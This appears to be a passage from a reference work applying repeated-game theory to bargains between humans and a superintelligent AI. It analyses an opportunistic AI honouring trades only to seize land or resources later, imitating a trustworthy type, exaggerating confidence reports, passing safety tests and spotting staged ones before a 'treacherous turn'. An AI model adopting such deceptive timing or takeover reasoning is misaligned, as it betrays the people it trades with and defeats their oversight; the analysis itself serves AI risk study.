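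People supply money as well as work. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, study an economy in which workers' savings help to pay for automation until the machines earn enough to finance their own expansion. Automation leaves fewer tasks that need people, but better tools and more capital can raise the value of the tasks that remain. Total labour income falls to zero only if the cumulative effect of losing tasks exceeds the cumulative effect of these gains by a margin that grows without limit. Adding more artificial workers lowers human income if they are close enough substitutes for people, and otherwise raises it.

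Even if total labour income vanishes, the last workers may do well. Edhan and Hellman assume that a job needs a person as long as any of its core tasks needs one. When machines do 99 per cent of tasks, about 10 per cent of jobs with ten core tasks still need someone (this report's calculation). Average pay in the remaining jobs can hold steady or rise as their number falls. Only a few people would then hold humanity's leverage, and an AI could keep them content while breaking its promises to everyone else.

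Edhan and Hellman also find that an investor may start relying less on workers' savings while those savings still bring a net benefit, because the savings will shrink later and cutting them off suddenly is expensive. An AI that expected human labour to lose its value would have a similar reason to make itself independent early, which might end the bargain sooner.

### A bargain that fails while humans are still useful

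Write a_t and g_t for the values of a and g in round t. If humans stop supplying for good after a seizure, the AI honours in round t only if

g_t ≤ δa_{t+1} + δ²a_{t+2} + δ³a_{t+3} + …

The right-hand side is what all later trade is worth to the AI now, assuming that it honours every bargain. Suppose trade is worth 1 to the AI in round 0 and 10 per cent less in each round after that, for ever. Let δ be 0.99 and let the extra from seizing stay at 1. Later trade is then always worth 8.17 times as much as trade in the current round. (The numbers in this example and in the table below are calculations made for this reference.)

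In round 0, the AI would gain 1 by seizing but lose future trade worth 8.17, so it honours the bargain. Future trade is worth 2.85 in round 10 and 1.10 in round 19, still more than the AI would gain by seizing. In round 20 it is worth only 0.99, so the AI seizes. Trade in that round still has 12 per cent of its original value, and it would never have fallen to zero.

Humans can foresee this, so they withhold in round 20. They also withhold in every later round, because the AI has even less to lose by then. In round 19 the AI therefore has no later trade to protect, so it would seize then too. The failure spreads back to round 0 as it did in the five-round game, although this game has no last round and both sides could gain from trade in every round.

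The result is the same if the AI seizes only with some probability. Humans supply only when the AI might honour the bargain, so whenever they supply, honouring must be one of the AI's best moves. The AI therefore cannot expect more than it would get from an unbroken run of honoured bargains, and from round 20 onwards that is too little to deter it from seizing.

| Trade shrinks each round by | Value of later trade, compared with trade in the current round | Round in which honouring first fails | Value of trade in that round, compared with round 0 |
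|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49.3 times | 388 | 2% |
| 5% | 15.8 times | 54 | 6% |
| 10% | 8.17 times | 20 | 12% |
| 20% | 3.81 times | 6 | 26% |
| 50% | 0.98 times | 0 | 100% |

A slower decline in human usefulness delays the first failure, but trade still unravels from that point. A rapid decline can break the bargain immediately, even though humans are then as useful as they will ever be.

The AI can honour the bargain indefinitely if the extra gain from seizing also shrinks by 10 per cent a round. In round 20, later trade is still worth only 0.99, but seizing now brings just 0.12, and the ratio between the two is the same in every round. The AI's choice depends on the ratio of g_t to a_t. With trade shrinking by 10 per cent a round, the AI honours the bargain as long as this ratio never exceeds 8.17. If trade kept its value, the limit would be 99.

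The bargain can survive a brief rise in temptation above the limit. If the AI would seize in round 7 but not in later rounds, humans can withhold in round 7 and resume in round 8. The AI then still has something to lose by seizing in round 6. The whole bargain unravels only if the temptation stays above the limit from some round onwards.

Benoît and Krishna (1998), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, give an example in which a small change in payoffs matters more than the length of the game. Two players repeat a prisoner's dilemma forever, but their discount factor gradually falls towards one half. Each gets 2 per round if both cooperate. If a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5, cooperation is impossible, however slowly the discount factor falls. If the defector gets 4, cooperation can last, provided the fall is slow enough. With a discount factor of one half, future cooperation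 is worth 2, which is enough to deter a player who would gain 2 by defecting, but not one who would gain 3.

### What an AI could still take

If humans had only their labour to offer, an AI's temptation to cheat them might well shrink along with the value of trade. An AI that cheats a worker gains one round of unpaid work, and that gain falls as the work loses value.

Land does not become less useful to an AI when its owners' labour does, and Barnett expects a growing population of AGIs to bid up its price. Renting land to the AI would keep trade going longer than selling it, but the AI could then escape all future rent by seizing the land. Power stations and fuel raise the same problem whenever energy is scarce. The post *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* guesses that most people will eventually live on investments or redistribution, even if wages stay high. They would be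 comfortable as long as others respected their property, but they would own a lot that others could seize and have little they could withhold to prevent it.

The bargain could fail even if human labour kept its value, because the AI's gain from seizing could still grow, as in an economy where wages stay flat while everything else grows. Suppose trade is worth 1 to the AI in every round and δ is 0.99, so that later trade is always worth 99. If the extra gain from seizing starts at 1 and grows by 1 per cent a round, it exceeds 99 in round 462, and trade unravels from there (calculated for this reference).

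Chips are harder to classify. They wear out and become obsolete, so a stock of chips loses value unless someone keeps adding new ones. If humans alone could run the factories, an AI that seized the existing chips would risk losing its supply of new ones. But a shortage of chips, which gives human labour a comparative advantage, also makes human-owned chips more tempting to seize.

Salib and Goldstein note that violence destroys resources the AI could have bought, which makes seizing less attractive. They suggest that humans might strengthen this effect with an automatic system that would destroy valuable resources after a takeover. This would reduce g if the AI could not disable the system first. The AI might also be able to seize land even in a round when humans supplied nothing, which would turn the trust game into pure predation.

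Treaties between Europeans and Native Americans show what can happen to a weaker party that still has land. Yudkowsky and Soares, in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, point out that Europeans broke some of these treaties once the tribes could no longer resist. They add in a footnote that in other cases a European faction mostly kept its word, and that some of those tribes still exist.

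The Native nations around the Great Lakes lost their value to a stronger ally, which is closer to what humans would lose. Many of them fought beside Britain against the United States in the War of 1812. At the peace talks in Ghent in 1814, Britain first demanded a protected territory for them, then dropped the demand. Article IX of the treaty committed the United States only to restore the rights and possessions the nations had held in 1811. The United States kept expanding into their lands after 1815, and Britain did not go to war to stop it.

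The parallel is limited because Britain abandoned its allies to a rival rather than seizing their land itself. Defending them would have meant another war, whereas a superintelligence might be able to spare humans using few of its resources. The two sides also did not know in 1812 that this would be their last war together, so the alliance did not unravel from a foreseen end. The case shows that an ally can lose protection as it becomes less useful, but it does not test backward induction.

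### When another round becomes less and less likely

In the examples above, another round always follows. *Repeated Games with Asymptotically Finite Horizons* (Bernheim and Dasgupta, 1995) studies games in which the chance of another round falls towards zero without ever reaching it. This has the same effect as a discount factor that falls towards zero, so the prospect of later trade becomes almost worthless, however much that trade would bring if it took place.

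Benoît and Krishna explain why this destroys cooperation when players have only a fixed list of moves and the single-round game has one equilibrium, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Away from that equilibrium, some player can always gain at least a fixed amount by deviating. Once another round is unlikely enough, no future punishment can outweigh that gain, so cooperation stops, and by backward induction it fails in every earlier round too. The trust game unravels in the same way, since the AI can only honour or seize.

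Cooperation can survive if the players can adjust the stakes continuously, as two firms can when they decide how much to produce. At the single-round equilibrium, each player is already making its best choice, so a slight change leaves it almost no worse off. A small step of size x towards cooperation can therefore give both players a gain roughly proportional to x, while the temptation to cheat is roughly proportional to x². Cutting the step to a tenth of its size cuts the gain to a tenth but the temptation to a hundredth. As the end becomes more likely, the players can keep cooperating on a smaller and smaller scale.

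The chance of another round must still fall slowly enough. Let δ_t now stand for the chance that round t takes place if the round before it did. Bernheim and Dasgupta's condition is that the sum

½ ln δ₁ + ¼ ln δ₂ + ⅛ ln δ₃ + …

does not fall to minus infinity. A rough derivation, made for this reference, shows where the halving comes from. Counting only the next round, cooperation on a scale of x_t is safe if x_t² ≤ δ_{t+1}x_{t+1}. Taking logarithms and dividing by 2 gives ln x_t ≤ ½ ln δ_{t+1} + ½ ln x_{t+1}. Applying this again to x_{t+1}, and so on, halves the weight on each later round. Since the scale cannot exceed some maximum, a sum of minus infinity would force the first x to be zero.

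This condition is easy to meet. A chance that halves every round falls slowly enough, but one that is squared every round, going from 0.9 to 0.81, 0.66, 0.43 and 0.19, falls too fast. Bernheim and Dasgupta proved that, given smooth payoffs and a single-round equilibrium that both players could improve on, no cooperation is possible if the condition fails. If it holds, and the decline follows a long relationship between patient players, almost any outcome that gives each player more than they could secure for themselves is possible.

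Trading in smaller amounts can keep a bargain with an AI from unraveling only if the extra gain from seizing shrinks faster than the value of the trade. If seizing half as much zinc brings half the extra gain, the ratio of temptation to trade stays the same and the bargain still unravels. Suppose instead that a deal of size x is worth x to the AI if it honours the deal and an extra x² if it seizes. Let the chance of a next round be 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, and so on, and let the deal sizes be 1/4, then 1/8, then 1/16, and so on. In the first round, the AI could gain an extra 1/16 by seizing, and the expected value of the next deal is 1/2 × 1/8, also 1/16. In the second round both figures are 1/64, and they remain equal in every later round, so honouring is always at least as good as seizing (figures calculated for this reference).

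This arrangement could work for materials or labour if small thefts were hardly worth the AI's effort. It would be much harder to apply to land, because humans cannot shrink the territory they live on as the end approaches.

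## Doubt about the AI's type: the Kreps–Wilson reputation model

In every bargain so far, humans have known that the AI will seize as soon as seizing pays, but they could hardly be so sure when they cannot observe its goals. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, replied to Selten by showing that even slight doubt of this kind can delay the unraveling until near the end. Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, illustrates what seems wrong with Selten's result with a chain store in 1,000 towns that has fought each of its first 100 competitors. By backward induction, competitor 101 should still enter and expect no price war, although the same reasoning has failed 100 times in a row.

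### A monopolist that may gain from fighting

Kreps and Wilson call the chain store a monopolist and its competitors entrants. The monopolist is either weak or strong.

| What happens in a town | The entrant gets | A weak monopolist gets | A strong monopolist gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| The entrant stays out | 0 | a | a |
| It enters, the monopolist accepts it | b | 0 | −1 |
| It enters, the monopolist fights | b − 1 | −1 | 0 |

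This table uses the paper's notation, in which a (above 1) is the monopolist's profit in a town without a rival and b (between 0 and 1) is what an entrant earns if it meets no resistance. Both symbols have different meanings in the trust game.

A weak monopolist has the same preferences as Selten's chain store and would rather accept an entrant than fight it. A strong one would rather fight, perhaps because its costs are unusual or because it enjoys being tough. The monopolist knows its own type, but the entrants start with only a probability p that it is strong. Each entrant sees everything that happened in earlier towns.

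They revise p by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for adjusting a probability to new evidence. Suppose p is 1/10 and a weak monopolist would fight one time in three. The chance of a fight is 0.1 from the strong type plus 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.3 from the weak type, or 0.4 in all. The strong type accounts for a quarter of that, so a fight raises p to 1/4. A strong monopolist never accepts an entrant, so if the monopolist accepts one, p falls to 0 for good and Selten's induction applies to all the remaining towns. If nobody enters, there is no new evidence and p stays the same.

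In equilibrium, when n towns are left, including the entrant's own, the entrant stays out if p is above bⁿ and enters if p is below it. In Kreps and Wilson's example, p starts at 1/10 and b is 1/2. While five or more towns remain, even a weak monopolist would certainly fight an entrant, because accepting one would invite all the others. The entrants know this and stay out, so the monopolist doesn't have to fight.

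With four towns left, a weak monopolist would no longer always fight. It would fight with probability 7/9, making the overall chance of a fight 80 per cent. With b at 1/2, entry is worthwhile only if that chance is below 50 per cent, so the entrant still stays out. With three towns left, the chance falls to 40 per cent and the entrant comes in. If the monopolist accepts it, the remaining two enter as well. If the monopolist fights, p rises to 1/4, which equals b², so the next entrant is indifferent and stays out with probability 1/a. In the last town, a weak monopolist never fights.

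The length of this uncertain phase depends on p and b but not on the number of towns, and it grows very slowly as p shrinks. Kreps and Wilson note that with b at 1/2, a one-in-a-thousand chance that the monopolist is strong keeps entrants out whenever more than ten towns remain. Over a very long row of towns, a weak monopolist's average payoff per town is therefore close to a if the entrants have any doubt, and 0 if they have none.

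Other equilibria exist, but they require entrants to hold odd beliefs. In one, with two towns and p at 2/3, even a strong monopolist accepts the first entrant because the second would take a fight as a sign of weakness. Kreps and Wilson rule out such beliefs by assuming that fighting never makes entrants think the monopolist is less likely to be strong. Play must then follow the pattern above, apart from ties.

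In *Reputation Effects*, Mailath (2007) distinguishes this kind of reputation from the looser kind that players have in an endless game, where past conduct is a guide to future conduct in some equilibria but not in others. Doubt about a player's type links past and future conduct directly, because a type persists from one round to the next.

### The same reasoning in the trust game

In the trust game, the AI takes the monopolist's place. A committed AI corresponds to the strong monopolist and an opportunistic AI to the weak one. Honouring a bargain corresponds to fighting, and humans who supply correspond to entrants who stay out. From here on, a and b have their trust-game meanings again, and p is humans' probability that the AI is committed. The derivation and figures that follow are this reference's own calculations.

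With one round left, a committed AI honours and an opportunistic one seizes. Humans expect pb − (1 − p)ℓ from supplying, which is at least 0 if

p ≥ ℓ/(b + ℓ) = q*.

This is the required trust. If humans stand to lose as much as they stand to gain, it is 1/2.

Suppose first that two rounds are left and p is at least q*. A patient enough opportunistic AI then does best to honour the bargain. Since both types honour, humans learn nothing and p stays the same. Humans therefore supply again in the last round, and the opportunistic AI seizes then.

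Now suppose p is below q*. If humans were certain that an opportunistic AI would seize, they would take an honoured bargain as proof that the AI was committed and supply in the last round, so an opportunistic AI would want to honour after all. If they were certain that it would honour, they would learn nothing from an honoured bargain and would withhold in the last round, so it would seize. Neither expectation can be right, so an opportunistic AI must honour with a probability between 0 and 1, set so that an honoured bargain raises p to exactly q*.

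Let h be the total chance that the AI honours, counting both types. By Bayes' rule, an honoured bargain raises p to p/h. Setting this equal to q* gives h = p/q*. But humans supply in the current round only if h is itself at least q*, so they need

p ≥ q* × q* = q*².

With three rounds left, an honoured bargain has to raise p to q*², so h is p/q*² and humans need p ≥ q*³ to supply. Each extra round multiplies this threshold by q*, so with n rounds left humans supply if p ≥ q*ⁿ. Since q* is below 1, the threshold is lower when the end is further away. In a long relationship humans supply even when p is small, because even an opportunistic AI has good reason to honour.

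An AI will only leave its choice to chance if both options are worth the same to it. Seizing brings a + g at once and nothing later. Honouring brings a now and, if humans supply in the next round, a chance to take a + g then. If humans supply with probability s, the two are equal when a + δs(a + g) = a + g, which gives

s = g/(δ(a + g)).

A probability cannot be above 1, so this works only if δ ≥ g/(a + g), the same patience an endless relationship requires. A less patient AI seizes at its first opportunity, and humans then supply in the first round only if p is already at least q*. Kreps and Wilson likewise found that a very impatient monopolist gives in to the first entrant.

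The next table applies this to the five-round game, with every payoff and δ set to 1 and p starting at 1/10. Each row assumes that in all earlier rounds humans supplied and the AI honoured.

| Round | Trust humans need | Trust they have | Humans supply | An opportunistic AI honours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 6% | 10% | 100% | 78% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 12.5% | 50% | 43% |
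| 4 | 25% | 25% | 50% | 33% |
| 5 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% |

If humans had no doubt about the AI's type, both sides would get 0. With the doubt, humans can expect 1.6 in total, 1 from the first round and 0.6 from the second. They gain nothing on average from rounds 3 to 5, where the chance that the AI honours is only just high enough to make supplying worthwhile. An opportunistic AI can expect 3.

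Humans may withhold trust only in the last three rounds, although an opportunistic AI may seize as early as the round before. A longer game adds rounds at the beginning in which trust is secure and leaves the end unchanged. Over 50 rounds, the AI would honour the first 46 bargains whatever its type, and the last four rounds would look like rounds 2 to 5 in the table.

In this model, cooperation lasts until near the end and then breaks down. An opportunistic AI seizes at some point in 51 per cent of these games. In the rest, humans stop supplying before it does. If humans still supply in round 5, an opportunistic AI always seizes. Doubt about its type can therefore keep it to the interim promise for nearly the whole relationship, but not to the lasting promise. The same doubt also hurts a committed AI, which has only a one in eight chance of still having human suppliers in round 5.

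An entrant in the chain-store game that doubts the monopolist's strength comes in, which gives the monopolist a chance to fight and build a reputation. But in the trust game, humans who doubt the AI withhold, so it has no way to show them anything. They never resume, because the trust they need rises as the end approaches. The AI therefore depends on the trust humans bring to the first round and cannot build a reputation if that trust is too low.

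Humans are a single lasting player here, whereas each entrant plays only once, but this makes no difference. Kreps and Wilson report that their equilibrium stays the same if the monopolist meets one entrant repeatedly. In the trust game, an honoured bargain in the insecure rounds raises p only to the point where the next round is worth nothing to humans on average, so they have no reason to take a loss now to learn more.

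Camerer and Weigelt's *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model* studies a similar game as a model of lending. A lender decides eight times whether to lend, and a borrower decides whether to repay. There is a small chance that the borrower prefers to repay. The equilibrium follows the same pattern, in that a borrower who would rather default still repays early on, then defaults more and more often.

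Betrayal in the trust game is also always visible, which strengthens the AI's reason to behave. Kreps and Wilson concede that they chose a setting where one slip ruins a reputation, and that this fragility seems to make reputation powerful. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, analyze a case where the evidence is less clear. An AI agent reports how confident it is about a task, and a user who is unsure of its honesty and ability decides whether to delegate. With two periods, there is no equilibrium in which an agent that wants as much paid work as possible always reports honestly. If the user believed such an agent was honest, a failed task would look like an honest mistake, so the agent could exaggerate safely. In the final period the agent has no more reason to protect its reputation, so if the user delegates only on a high report, it reports high confidence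 in every task.

### When humans have much more to lose

The insecure phase is short in the five-round game because humans lose only as much from a seizure as they gain from an honoured bargain. If they lose more, q* is closer to 1 and its powers shrink much more slowly. The table shows how many rounds must remain for humans to supply at all.

| A seizure costs humans | Required trust in the last round | p = 1/10 | p = 1/100 | p = 1/1,000 |
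|---|---|---|---|---|
| as much as a bargain brings (ℓ = b) | 50% | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| 9 times as much | 90% | 22 | 44 | 66 |
| 99 times as much | 99% | 230 | 459 | 688 |
| 999 times as much | 99.9% | 2,302 | 4,603 | 6,905 |

Cutting p, the probability humans assign to the AI being committed, from 1/10 to 1/1,000 roughly triples the number of rounds. Multiplying the loss by about a hundred increases the number of rounds by about the same factor. For large losses, the number is close to ℓ/b times the natural logarithm of 1/p. It therefore depends far more on the size of the possible loss than on how likely humans think it is that the AI is committed.

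If ℓ = 99b and p = 1/10, a relationship of 229 rounds would never begin, even if the AI were in fact committed and both sides would have gained in every round. A relationship of 1,000 rounds would begin, and humans would supply in each of the first 771.

How the game ends depends on how much the AI stands to gain from a seizure. If a and g are equal and δ is 1, humans supply with a probability of one half in each later round. Trade then lasts about one more round on average, and only about 1 per cent of games end in a seizure. Humans are fairly safe, but they lose more than 200 rounds of possible trade. If g is instead 99 times a, the AI's gain from a seizure is on the same scale as humans' loss. The AI will then hold back only if it is nearly certain of further trade, so in equilibrium humans supply with a probability of 99 per cent in each later round, and about 49 per cent of games end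 in a seizure.

Oddly, humans supply more readily to an AI with a greater temptation to seize. This happens because, in an equilibrium where both sides randomize, each side's probabilities must keep the other side indifferent. Real people might not behave that way, so the figures for the end of the game deserve less confidence than the number of rounds it takes for trade to begin.

### Smaller and more frequent rounds

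Shorter rounds make the insecure phase shorter, because the number of insecure rounds is fixed. Kreps and Wilson consider playing K times as often for stakes that are K times smaller. In their model, the insecure phase depends on how many more chances the monopolist has to show its toughness, so it still covers the same number of rounds but takes up only 1/K of the time. As K grows, entrants stay out until "the very last instant".

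The same holds in the trust game if b and ℓ shrink together, because q* depends only on their ratio. With ℓ at 99b and p at 1/10, humans may withhold in any of the last 229 rounds. That is more than two centuries if rounds are yearly, 19 years if they are monthly, and less than eight months if they are daily. A relationship too short to get started with yearly bargains could therefore get started with daily ones. Work and raw materials are well suited to small, frequent trades. Humans who maintain servers and are paid every evening risk one day's work, and those who deliver zinc by the truckload risk one truckload.

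A catastrophic loss does not shrink in this way. If the AI could take everything humans have in any round, shortening the rounds would reduce what humans gain from each bargain but not what they could lose. Suppose humans would lose the equivalent of 99 years of honoured bargains whenever a seizure came. With yearly rounds, they need 230 rounds still to run. With monthly rounds, ℓ is 1,188 times b, and they need 2,737 rounds, or 228 years. With daily rounds, they again need about 228 years. Splitting the trade therefore barely changes the length of the insecure phase (all figures were calculated for this reference).

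Much of the worry about superintelligence concerns losses of this second sort. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a "treacherous turn", in which an AI with goals of its own appears aligned until it has enough capability or autonomy that humans can no longer intervene. Such an AI would wait until a single act could make the human response irrelevant, rather than commit a series of small thefts, the first of which would put humans on their guard.

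Frequent small bargains therefore help only if something outside the bargain limits how much the AI can take in one round. Humans might keep most of their assets where the AI could not quickly reach them, or hand over materials only as the AI used them up. It is doubtful that such limits would hold against a superintelligence. If they do not, humans need either a very long horizon or a p that is close to q* from the start. With ℓ at 99b, a p close to q* means being nearly 99 per cent sure that the AI is committed.

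### Everyone may know the AI's type

Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, reached similar results independently and published them in the same journal issue. Their established firm always loses by fighting, but entrants allow a small probability ε that it follows a fixed rule of fighting everyone. They suggest that a firm might do so because, for example, it has bound itself in advance, or because its conduct in these towns may be part of a larger game that the entrants cannot see. An AI could likewise be committed to honouring its bargains because someone had bound it or because of how it was trained, rather than because honouring them served it better in each round.

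In Milgrom and Roberts's model, firms also differ in how much a fight costs them, and entrants differ in how much they could earn elsewhere, so some entrants may test the firm. Milgrom and Roberts calculate a limit on how many would enter if the firm fought every time. Suppose unopposed entry is worth 1, entry that meets a fight is worth 0, and every entrant could earn at least 0.75 elsewhere. If ε is one in a thousand, at most 4 will ever enter, however many towns there are. The limit is 9 if ε is one in a million and 14 if it is one in a billion. They also find that a firm will pay more for its reputation if it can use it more often or sooner, which fits the advantage of frequent bargains.

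One of their examples removes doubt about the type itself. A firm faces two entrants in turn, and a fight would cost it 0.2. In the first of three equally likely situations, the firm is a predator that fights automatically. In the other two, it is an ordinary firm that would rather share the market. The first entrant always knows which situation has arisen. The second entrant can recognize the third situation but cannot tell the first two apart. The firm knows whether it is a predator, but if it is not, it cannot tell whether the second entrant knows this.

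Suppose the third situation has arisen, so both entrants know that the firm is ordinary. If the first one enters, the firm still fights, because as far as it can tell, there is an even chance that the second entrant is unsure of the firm's type and will stay out after a fight. That would be worth 1 to the firm, so its expected gain from fighting is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, compared with 0 for sharing. The first entrant foresees this and stays out, although it knows that the firm is not a predator.

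The trust game has a simple counterpart, calculated for this reference. Two rounds are left, every payoff is 1, δ is 1, and humans have found out that the AI is opportunistic. The AI thinks there is a probability r that they have not found out and still trust it enough to supply in the last round. Seizing now would bring it 2. Honouring brings it 1 now and an expected 2r in the last round, so it honours if r is at least one half. Humans who know its type can then supply in the first of these rounds, gain 1, and withhold in the last. They do better than humans who don't know its type. They also do better than if their discovery were common knowledge, because they would then withhold in both rounds and get nothing.

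This matters for any method of inspecting an AI's goals. If humans discovered that the AI was opportunistic, announcing it would wreck the bargain at once, but the discovery might do them little harm before the last round if they kept it secret. The AI would have a reason to find out what they knew, and that might be hard to hide from a superintelligence.

### Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma

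In the "Gang of Four" model, from *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson, 1982), two players repeat the game a known number of times. In each round, both get 1 if they both cooperate and 0 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets more than 1 and the cooperator gets less than 0.

The paper adds a small probability p that the first player can play only tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's previous move. In any equilibrium of the kind Kreps and Wilson use, the number of rounds in which either player defects has an upper limit that depends on p and the payoffs but not on the length of the game. Rasmusen (2005), in *Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information*, illustrates this with a limit of 2,500. A game of 2,500 rounds might contain no cooperation, but in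 a game of 10,000 rounds both players would cooperate in at least 7,500.

The proof compares what a rational first player gets by revealing that it is rational with what it gets by continuing to imitate tit-for-tat. If it defects after the other player has cooperated, which tit-for-tat never does, both sides know that it is rational and defect for the rest of the game. It gains from that one defection and gets nothing more. If it keeps imitating tit-for-tat, the second player can earn at least about p for each remaining round by cooperating until the first defection. An imitator of tit-for-tat never ends up more than one round's difference behind its opponent, so the first player earns nearly as much. With enough rounds left, that is more than it could gain from a single defection. If a lone defector gets 1.5, a lone cooperator loses 1 and p is 1/10, the paper's formula implies that the first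 player imitates tit-for-tat with certainty as long as more than 72 rounds remain (calculated for this reference).

These limits are loose. Kreps and colleagues point out that if the payoffs are the same and the first player is certain to play tit-for-tat, their formula allows defection in the last ten rounds, though it should occur only in the last one.

Rasmusen uses a related case to show why such a small probability has so much effect. Each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other loses 5. There are 10,001 rounds, and the first player has a 1 per cent chance of being a type that cooperates until the other defects. Even if the first player would defect in every round when it is not this type, the second should begin by cooperating. Doing so has a 99 per cent chance of losing 5 once and a 1 per cent chance of gaining 50,010,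 for an average gain of about 495. Defecting from the start gains 0.1 on average. The second player risks little by testing the first, because it can stop cooperating as soon as the first one defects.

Humans may not be able to test a superintelligence while risking so little. If they would lose only 5 from a first betrayal, trusting the AI can be worth trying even when it will probably betray them. But a betrayal that took everything might leave them no chance to try again, so they would need to be more confident that the AI would cooperate before trusting it.

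Kreps and colleagues also studied a prisoner's dilemma in which the only doubt is whether one of the players enjoys mutual cooperation. The other player is known to prefer defecting in the last round whatever it believes, so neither gains from a good reputation and both defect throughout. Cooperation becomes possible, though not certain, if each player has this doubt about the other. In the trust game, doubt about the AI alone can be enough, because humans cannot cheat and would willingly supply in the last round to an AI they trusted.

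## Where the reputation effect fails

In the calculations above, every round of the trust game had the same stakes. A real relationship with a superintelligence might begin with server maintenance and end with control of the power supply, in which case humans may learn very little from the early rounds about how it would act in the late ones.

### A large final prize

Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models someone who must decide whether to trust a person whose motives are uncertain and who can show reliability only through actions. Reliable service builds a reputation, which can support a long relationship without a binding contract. But in some situations the trusted person gains more by exploiting that reputation than by preserving it.

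Suppose the trust game lasts five rounds, with every payoff at 1 in the first four and at 100 in the fifth. Humans think there is a 60 per cent chance that the AI is committed, and δ is 1. (These figures are this reference's own.) An opportunistic AI would get 2 by seizing in round 1 and nothing afterwards, but it would get 4 + 200 = 204 by honouring the four small bargains and then seizing. It therefore honours the first four for certain, just as a committed AI does. Humans learn nothing about the AI from those rounds, and Bayes' rule leaves their belief at 0.6/(0.6 + 0.4), or 60 per cent. They supply in round 5 because this is more than the required trust of 50 per cent, and they have a 40 per cent chance of losing 100.

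An opportunistic AI can also pass for a committed one when all rounds are the same size, but only if it is patient. An impatient AI, perhaps one that expects its developers to replace it, might have a δ of 0.4. With equal stakes, honouring once and then seizing would be worth 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.8 to it, less than the 2 it could get by seizing immediately. It would therefore seize in round 1, and humans would lose 1 and learn its type. With the large fifth round, honouring four times and then seizing is worth 6.7 to the same AI, so it waits. Humans can then expect 24 in total, compared with 62 if the first round had exposed the impatient AI.

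If humans start with too little trust for round 5, say a p of 1/10, an opportunistic AI must sometimes seize early, as in the Kreps–Wilson equilibrium, so that honoured bargains can raise humans' belief to 50 per cent. A 1 in 200 chance of a prize worth 200 is enough to make up for the 1 that the AI forgoes in round 4, so in equilibrium humans refuse the large bargain 199 times out of 200, even after four honoured ones. This keeps humans fairly safe, but a committed AI almost never gets the chance to honour the bargain that matters most.

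This protection works only if humans know which round is the large one and can still refuse it. They may be unable to do either if the AI takes what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a "treacherous turn", behaving well only until it is strong enough to strike. Passing safety tests is then no evidence of good intentions, since an AI with bad intentions would pass them too.

Humans could respond by making the early temptations bigger. They would have to offer a patient opportunistic AI an extra gain of more than 200 to get it to reveal itself in round 4, which normally means risking about as much as in round 5. A staged opportunity that only looked that valuable would avoid the risk, but a superintelligence might well recognize that it was staged. Splitting the large bargain into many small ones would help only if the thing being bargained over can be divided, and control of a power grid may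 not be.

### Which types humans imagine

The reputation effect also depends on what kinds of AI humans consider possible. Some imagined types could change the outcome almost entirely, but, as Wolitzky points out, a small chance that Selten's chain store always accepts its rivals would have no effect.

Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved that in a long enough finite game between two players, a suitably chosen "crazy" type, however unlikely, can support almost any outcome that gives each player more than the other could hold them down to. In the simpler of their two constructions, the crazy type follows a pattern of play as long as everyone else does, and after any departure it switches permanently to the single-round equilibrium. An ordinary player who departs from the pattern makes a quick gain and then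 gets the low single-round payoff until the end. One who conforms risks a loss in one round for a small chance of getting the pattern's higher payoff in all the others. If enough rounds remain, conforming is worth more, so ordinary players conform too.

Their theorems cover games in which the players move at the same time, but the trust game has the same weakness. Suppose a seizure is only a small theft, and humans think the AI might be a type that steals in every fourth round and honours the other three bargains, then honours every bargain in the last 20 rounds. If humans ever refuse to supply, this type steals at every later opportunity. An opportunistic AI would gain by imitating it until near the end. Humans would tolerate the thefts, because refusing to supply in one of those rounds would save them 1 but end all later trade. With every payoff at 1, humans would average 0.5 a round before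 the last 20 rounds, instead of 1, and the AI would average 1.25 (worked out for this reference). Humans have no mathematical reason to imagine a faithful AI rather than this extortionate one.

Fudenberg and Maskin suggest judging an equilibrium by the kind of irrationality it needs. *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1989) avoids most of that judgement for games in which a long-lived player meets a series of short-lived opponents. If there is any chance that the long-lived player is a type that always follows the fixed strategy the player would most like to commit to, then in every equilibrium a patient enough player gets almost as much as it would if its opponents knew it was committed. This holds whatever other types the opponents imagine.

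The proof relies on a limit to how often opponents can be surprised. Suppose they respond as the player wants whenever they think the committed action is more than 50 per cent likely. Each time they think it is less likely and the player takes it anyway, Bayes' rule at least doubles the probability they assign to the player being the committed type. A probability that starts at one in a thousand can double at most nine times without exceeding 1, so a player who always takes the committed action has at most nine rounds in which opponents don't respond as the player wants.

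*Reputation* (Manea, 2016) gives a formula for the resulting minimum payoff. If a round is worth 1 to the player when opponents respond well and 0 at worst, nine bad rounds leave an average payoff of at least δ⁹, where δ is the player's discount factor. That is 0.91 if δ is 0.99, but only 0.39 if δ is 0.9 (calculated for this reference). The theorem therefore assumes a player patient enough that a few bad rounds at the start hardly matter. A digital system might be that patient, but if there is an end date, the bad rounds must also be few compared with the rounds that remain.

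This guarantee does not extend to the trust game. Levine and Fudenberg warn that their result needs changing when players do not move simultaneously, because opponents may be unable to tell different strategies apart. Humans who withhold trust never find out what the AI would have done, so its behaviour cannot surprise them. Pei (2020), in *Trust and Betrayals*, studies an endless trust game with the same required trust, and notes that such results guarantee the long-lived player nothing above 0. The finite trust game has a definite solution if the AI is either opportunistic or always honours trust, but the solution depends on that choice of alternative type.

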